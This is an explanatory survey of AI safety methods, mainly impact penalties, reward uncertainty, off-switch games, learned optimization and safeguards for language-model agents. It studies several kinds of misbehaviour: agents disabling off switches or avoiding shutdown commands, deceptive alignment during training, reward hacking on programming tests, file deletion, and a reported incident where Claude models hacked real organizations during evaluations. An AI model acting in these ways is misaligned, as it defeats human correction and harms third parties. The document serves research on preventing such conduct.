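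Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, but later it encounters lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava, because Alice never thought to penalize it.

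Their robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\* · φ ] )

Here φ lists the features of a route, such as how much grass it crosses. w\* contains the weights Alice truly gives those features, and w̃ contains the weights she wrote down. E averages over the routes the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since the training environment contains no lava, any true weight for lava is equally consistent with what she wrote, so the robot stays unsure about lava even if it is confident about grass.

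Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make the robot careful. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross it to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot judge each route by the worst of the rewards it considers plausible. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took its given reward literally, even when it had no feature that identified lava. It did worse when a classifier trained without lava first sorted each square into a familiar type.

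This method needs a reference point, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline, because a worst case is bad only compared with something. The choice of reference point can change which route the robot takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by comparing routes with the robot's average behaviour in training. They acknowledge that the robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot must treat some reward close to the true one as possible from the start.

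Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design is limited by its assumption that the reward is correct in the training environment. If designers tested the recommender on real users and were pleased with the viewing figures, the recommender would infer that they wanted exactly what they got.

In an assistance game, the agent tries to serve a person's preferences and learns about them from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Let U be the action's value to the person. If the person always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is

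Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the person will stop the action if it is bad, so the incentive to wait is 0.5. If the chance of harm falls to 1 per cent, acting has an expected value of 0.94 and waiting 0.99. The incentive is then only 0.05, and it falls to zero when the robot is certain.

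A robot that is certain of its values and expects the person to make mistakes would rather disable its off switch. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a robot will also disable the switch if it is certain of values that are wrong.

An agent with an impact penalty receives the same penalty for disabling its off-switch, however strong the evidence that its reward is correct. It disables the switch whenever the reward it gains by doing so exceeds the penalty. An agent in an assistance game may defer to the human without such a penalty, but only while it is uncertain about what the human wants.

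### Confident and wrong

Taylor and colleagues gave an example in 2016 of what could happen when the uncertainty ends. If a slightly flawed learning system became confident that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, it might have a strong incentive to acquire resources and put as many people as possible on opiates.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this warning with a calculation. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a kind of assistance game. In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human knows which, but the AI does not. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

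The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, and the human then gets −50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, while the best possible outcome is only 2, so the human expects to lose. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI ignores it. The AI is still uncertain about θ, but the error is in a part of its model that it treats as certain.

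Hard-coding obedience to the command raises the expected value to 0.9. However, Carey shows that a faulty AI may then avoid situations in which people can give the command.

Turner and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that their penalty encourages passivity without needing a correct model of human preferences, but a large enough error in the reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If Carey's faulty AI learned that θ was 1, it would value the risky action at 54 and the safe one at 1. For the AI to prefer the safe action, the penalty would have to deduct over 53 more from the risky action than from the safe one.

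A recommender in an assistance game could make the same mistake. If it assumed that people watch what is good for them, it would interpret every extra hour of viewing as approval and grow more confident in the wrong objective. An impact penalty could still discourage drastic actions, so designers may want both kinds of caution. But neither would stop the recommender from showing harmful videos every evening once it was confident.

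### Whether impact can be measured without human values

An impact penalty would be especially useful if designers could set it up without knowing what people value. Shah calls this property objectivity and doubts that a penalty can have it while also being safe and useful.

*Low impact* considers penalizing only unusual consequences, as a way to separate good effects from bad ones without referring to values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, but very few release self-replicating machines, so the rule would penalize only the release. But if an AI is shutting down a nuclear plant, people want it to release as little radiation as possible, not a typical amount. The rule fails here because people care about the direction of the change as well as its size.

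Krakovna mainly worries that air molecules and other details people don't care about would dominate such a measure. Designers could hide these details by limiting the agent to what people can perceive, but then the agent might also miss a poisonous gas. She suspects that no impact measure can be both useful and entirely free of human values.

She does not think it has to be. In her view, designing an impact measure only needs to be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, and partial information may be enough. Turner and colleagues describe one method that infers preferences from the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a room contains intact vases, people have probably taken care not to break them. Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of things people care about. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to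 clean, and then to make widgets, and keeping these as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalized for breaking vases or making a mess without anyone having to list the possible accidents.

Vaniver, a pseudonymous contributor to the same debate, doubts that this makes the problem much smaller, because splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately. Some side effects are good, so people want to avoid only the harmful ones, and identifying those requires much of the knowledge about values that designers hoped to do without. Vaniver thinks a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but does not think finding the measure first brings the solution closer. Still, the work might suggest new ways to convey values, such as asking people how different two outcomes are instead of which is better.

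Krakovna's reply is convincing for damage such as broken vases, but partial information helps much less when the task is harmful. Suppose designers make users' wellbeing the only auxiliary goal, worth up to 1 each evening, with γ = 0.996. A harmful video lowers wellbeing by 0.3 for one evening compared with showing nothing. The auxiliary value falls by only 0.3 out of about 250, because the recommender could still spend every later evening making people happy. With λ = 0.67 and the original scaling, the deduction is about 0.0008. A video that raised wellbeing by 0.3 would get the same deduction, since the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

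So even the right goal helps little as an auxiliary goal, because the penalty preserves the recommender's ability to make people happy but doesn't reward it for doing so. To change which video ranks first, designers would have to do value specification by putting wellbeing into the task reward.

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, thought that attainable utility preservation aimed to prevent only catastrophic side effects. If so, he argued, an AI that was safe only because of the penalty would not be safe for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget, making someone more successful, or recommending videos. People would have to reserve it for reducing threats to humanity's survival, where lesser damage might be worth risking.

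### Power, damage and values

Relative reachability is an impact penalty that protects options rather than targeting power. It partly remedies misspecified values, because it helps when the reward leaves out something the agent could permanently destroy. Designers don't have to state what the values are to get this benefit.

Attainable utility preservation with random goals is meant to limit both lasting damage and gains in power. Naiff and Goel describe the reluctance to amass power as a bonus of preserving the ability to achieve many goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a title about power, but the original paper it includes still begins with designers who misspecify a reward and an agent that does irreversible damage before they can correct it.

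The description fits Turner's own-reward version best, because it penalizes only gains. That version would let the recommender keep harming its users indefinitely, as long as it did not become better at holding their attention.

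## Penalties in the training of neural networks

The argument that a penalized agent is still a maximizer depends on the agent looking for the best policy under its new reward. The gridworld agents did so because their programmers gave them a procedure for finding that policy. Developers now mostly train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. They use reward to decide how to adjust those weights. After training, the network acts without receiving any reward, and it may or may not pursue the penalized reward used to train it.

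### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay that also corrected his own earlier view, Turner discussed policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO). These methods let a network act and then adjust its weights so that actions that brought more reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner argued that reward strengthens some ways of thinking over others, and that this alone gives no reason to expect the network to come to want reward.

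Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to notice the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn how the button works, but training has never strengthened any thought of pressing it. A robot that cared about tidying would also have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually make the robot care about the button.

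Turner and colleagues prove that learning converges on the best penalized policy, but their proof does not settle the matter because it assumes an agent that never stops exploring. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The same kind of theorem implies that a person is certain to travel across the world for any drug that is rewarding enough.

Suppose training deducts 0.3 from a robot's reward each time it smashes a vase. On Turner's account, the deduction makes smashing less likely next time. The robot might develop a habit of walking around vases, or a general caution near shelves, without keeping a running total of its impact. It would then have no reason to look for plans that lower its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place.

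Training can still exploit a flaw in the measure. If the robot happens to save time by breaking a vase in a way the penalty doesn't count, training reinforces that behavior even though the robot never looked for a loophole. Language models often earn reward in unintended ways, for example by writing the expected answers to a programming test into their code. Turner distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

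A habit may also give less protection than a calculated penalty in situations that never came up in training. A planning agent can reject a catastrophic plan it has never tried, because it calculates the penalty before acting. A network incurs penalties only for what it does during training, so its response to a new opportunity depends on how its habits generalize.

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that, contrary to Turner's account, reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers only policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. He has since become less confident about language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that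 ordinary training will not produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake.

### Learned objectives

A trained network might also be a maximizer with a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although its designers optimized it to keep water in. Many networks may be like the bottle cap, but training could produce one that searches if searching helps it score well.

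The network's internal objective then only needs to have produced high scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so training does not favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors, the agent might ignore the doors and head for any red object.

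A penalty can go wrong in the same way. If every vase in training is blue, an agent that has learned to protect blue things incurs no more penalties than one that has learned to protect vases. In a house with white vases, the first agent might break them all while doing its task but still avoid a blue bucket.

The arguments about maximizers apply to such an agent, but nobody wrote the objective it maximizes. The penalty strength λ also loses its clear meaning. Raising λ changes which networks do well in training, but the resulting network may trade impact against success at a rate other than the one λ sets, or give impact no weight. In the extreme case that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a capable network with different aims behaves during training as if it shared its designers' objective. Its low impact in training would then be little evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

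Outer alignment is the problem of writing an objective that matches what designers want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a network to adopt it. An impact penalty changes the written objective, so it bears mainly on outer alignment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Turner himself said the approach does not deal with inner alignment. He also doubted that maximizing an objective was a natural way to think about producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI.

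### The SafeLife experiments

In 2020, Turner and colleagues ran the main test of attainable utility preservation on neural networks. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can move, do nothing, or create or destroy an adjacent cell. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, but not for sparing green patterns.

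The side effect score measures the difference between where the green cells are at the end of an episode and where they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

The penalized agent moved at random for its first 100,000 steps while a second network learned to summarize the agent's view as a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each action. The experimenters then used PPO to train the agent on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps, slowly raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with a PPO agent that had no penalty, usually over four sets of eight levels with five random seeds each.

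| Task | Side effects, as a share of unpenalized PPO | Task reward, compared with unpenalized PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Attainable utility preservation did worst where the level had more green cells. It earned less reward there than either PPO or DQN, another unpenalized learner, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, both in that task and when the task was to remove red cells. But it reduced reward more, and when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no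 reward.

In one task, the penalized agent earned 11 per cent more task reward than the unpenalized agent. The unpenalized agent therefore cannot have been close to maximizing that reward, because a perfect maximizer would earn at least as much as an agent that was also avoiding side effects. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty sped up learning by acting as extra guidance, which fits the view of reward as reinforcement.

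The agents' activity also declined gradually as λ rose. In the easier building task, the average reward fell from 30.9 at a final λ of 0.1 to 12.1 at 0.5, 3.2 at 1 and 0 at 5. Side effects fell from 2.19 to 0.99, 0.34 and 0 over the same values. These figures are averages over many training runs, so individual agents may have stopped more abruptly. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 was a poor exchange, because it reduced the reward by 61 per cent and the remaining side effects by only 55 per cent.

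The main results come from the levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the default version cut side effects by only 22 per cent and lost 19 per cent of the reward. A version that compressed the view into sixteen numbers, rather than one, reduced side effects by about as much and lost almost no reward. The experiment showed that an impact penalty can work on neural networks in a fairly complex game, but it could not show what objectives, if any, the networks had learned.

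### Checking the network instead

Hubinger doubts that adding an impact measure to the training objective would do much about inner alignment. Changing the objective does not remove the worry that a network does not share it. He allows that a penalty might happen to make a well-behaved network easier for training to find, but he sees no good way to know this in advance.

Hubinger would rather use the mathematics of impact to inspect a trained network. He hopes to separate the part of the network that searches for plans from the part that holds its goal, and to check that the search is value-neutral, meaning it serves all goals about equally well. If the video recommender, for example, is much better at raising viewing hours than at raising wellbeing, giving it to people who want both will shift the world towards viewing hours.

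For a search procedure f and a set of goals y, his proposed measure is

neutrality = SD of [ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(nothing) ]

Here f(y) is the policy the procedure finds for goal y, V_y is the value of a policy according to that goal, and SD is the standard deviation over the goals. Lower numbers mean a more neutral search. Suppose one procedure improves each of three goals by 5, and another improves them by 9, 3 and 3. The average change, which attainable utility preservation measures, is 5 for both, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 2.8 for the second.

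A procedure that improved performance on every goal by 500 would also be perfectly neutral, so this check would not limit power. Some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible, and including them makes any useful search look biased. One critic doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a network's search from its goal. Another feared that a deceptive network would appear neutral only while people were checking it. Hubinger answered that the check would examine the algorithm inside the network rather than its output, but agreed that the check would also need some guarantee that the network was not planning ahead to pass it.

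Matthew Barnett suggested using an impact penalty as temporary protection during training. A half-trained network may have bad goals and already be capable enough to do damage. Barnett imagined building each network around an explicit optimizer, so that designers could add the penalty directly to its internal objective and remove the penalty before release. The network would then not have to learn the penalty, but designers would have to know where the objective was and how to change it. Barnett admitted he found it hard to picture exactly how this would work.

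### Penalties on language-model agents

Language models now work as agents that run commands, send messages and edit files. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained such agents with penalties for specific harmful actions. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts at repairing a program all fail, each scores 0 and the network learns nothing. If one of the four also deletes files and loses 1 point for it, the average falls to −0.25. The destructive attempt is 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above, so training makes deletion less likely.

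By the same arithmetic, a penalty has no effect if none of the attempts includes the harmful action, or if all of them include it equally. This kind of training can therefore teach a network to stop doing things it sometimes does, but it can't directly teach the network to avoid a catastrophe it never attempts.

Li and Shi tested the method on a language model with 4 billion weights that performed real command-line tasks inside isolated containers. The penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, and the penalized agent issued about three times as many productive commands as one trained only on results. Both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would greatly reduce a more capable agent's success rate.

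When the experimenters removed the reward for success and trained on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run. A maximizer would also do nothing in that case. But a network can stop acting even when success is rewarded, because early in training it may never succeed, and its attempts then differ only in their penalties. To prevent this, Li and Shi also rewarded the correct alternative to each harmful action and gave the network a few demonstrations of it. They report that developers can phase out the penalty once the agent complies reliably, which suggests that the network has learned a habit and does not keep weighing impact against reward.

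This changes the training objective, but it is not a general impact measure because people wrote the list of harmful actions by hand. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used a similarly specific penalty on agents whose favours to one another may harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the share of favours the agents granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Telling the agents what their earlier changes had broken seemed to help them choose safer ways of granting favours without refusing as many, but such feedback changes what an agent knows rather than its objective.

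No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent with the penalty from attainable utility preservation. In the closest test, Overman and Bayati applied a penalty of the same form when the agent chose its actions, without changing its training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available moves in text adventure games. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the moves on one ethical concern, such as harm or honesty. The penalty for a move was the total difference between its five scores and those of the move with the fewest ethical violations. The system then chose the move with the highest rating after subtracting λ times the penalty.

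They adjusted λ after every move. With a target of 10 per cent, each avoidable violation raised λ by 0.09 and each clean move lowered it by 0.01. In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward was 39.5.

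This method changes the objective in the original sense, since a program picks the highest penalized score. It also avoids the uncertainty about what the network learned in training, because the penalty stays outside the network. But the overseers judge moves by human values, whereas attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could later achieve. The results support penalties as a way to combine several ethical judgements, but provide little evidence about random auxiliary goals.

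### Confirmation, blocks and written rules

Other current methods don't score impact against reward. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models on examples of careful tool use. They labelled each tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or paying for an order. In the examples, the agent asks for confirmation before any irreversible action.

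Training a network to imitate a careful agent mainly changes the selection rule. The network learns to do what such an agent would typically do next, instead of comparing the outcomes of its options by a penalized score. As with a quantilizer, the protection comes from the quality of the imitated behaviour, but the network lacks the quantilizer's guarantee.

On office tasks like those in training, the original model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and the first trained version took none. In an online shop whose tools it had never seen, the habit carried over only partly:

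| Model | Tasks completed in the shop | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on careful examples | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with tool effects shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Careful examples, then training to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67% | 5 |

The two models trained only on careful examples were better at shopping than the original but less likely to ask before paying, cancelling or refunding. The model that also learned to prefer good actions over bad ones took slightly fewer unconfirmed actions than the original but completed fewer tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. This resembles the agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors, although these results don't show that the network has an internal objective.

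Kovalenko and Redchych also tried to make specific bad actions less likely, using a fixed collection of mistakes, and found that this added nothing overall to training on good examples. Li and Shi succeeded with a different method, penalizing actions that their agent took while practising and rewarding the correct alternatives.

A block outside the network restricts which actions an agent can take. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guard that scores, from 0 to 1, how far an agent could undo a tool call. If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is w, a weight assigned to the relation between the two tools. If another tool only compensates for the action, the score is w multiplied by the share that remains after losses. With w = 1, a refund that loses a fifth of the money scores 0.8. An action that permanently uses something up, or has effects outside the system, scores 0. The guard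 blocks calls that are too hard to reverse, however useful they would be for the task.

Such a guard does not depend on the network's goals, but someone has to describe correctly how the tools affect one another. It also scores single actions coarsely, since a harmless email and an enormous payment can both have outside effects and score 0. Having the agent ask a person to approve such calls, as in the office tasks, would let the useful ones through.

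Developers also write rules and priorities in plain language. The instructions in the office tasks required the model to confirm irreversible actions, never to repeat a payment or a message, and to read current data before changing it. Such rules describe a restricted set of actions, but the network can still break them. The original model took 94 unconfirmed actions, which shows that a written rule can be weak without training or an outside block to support it.

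Even a well-trained agent can misjudge what its actions affect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. An impact penalty calculated from a model's own beliefs might have done little to stop them, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation expects no real damage.
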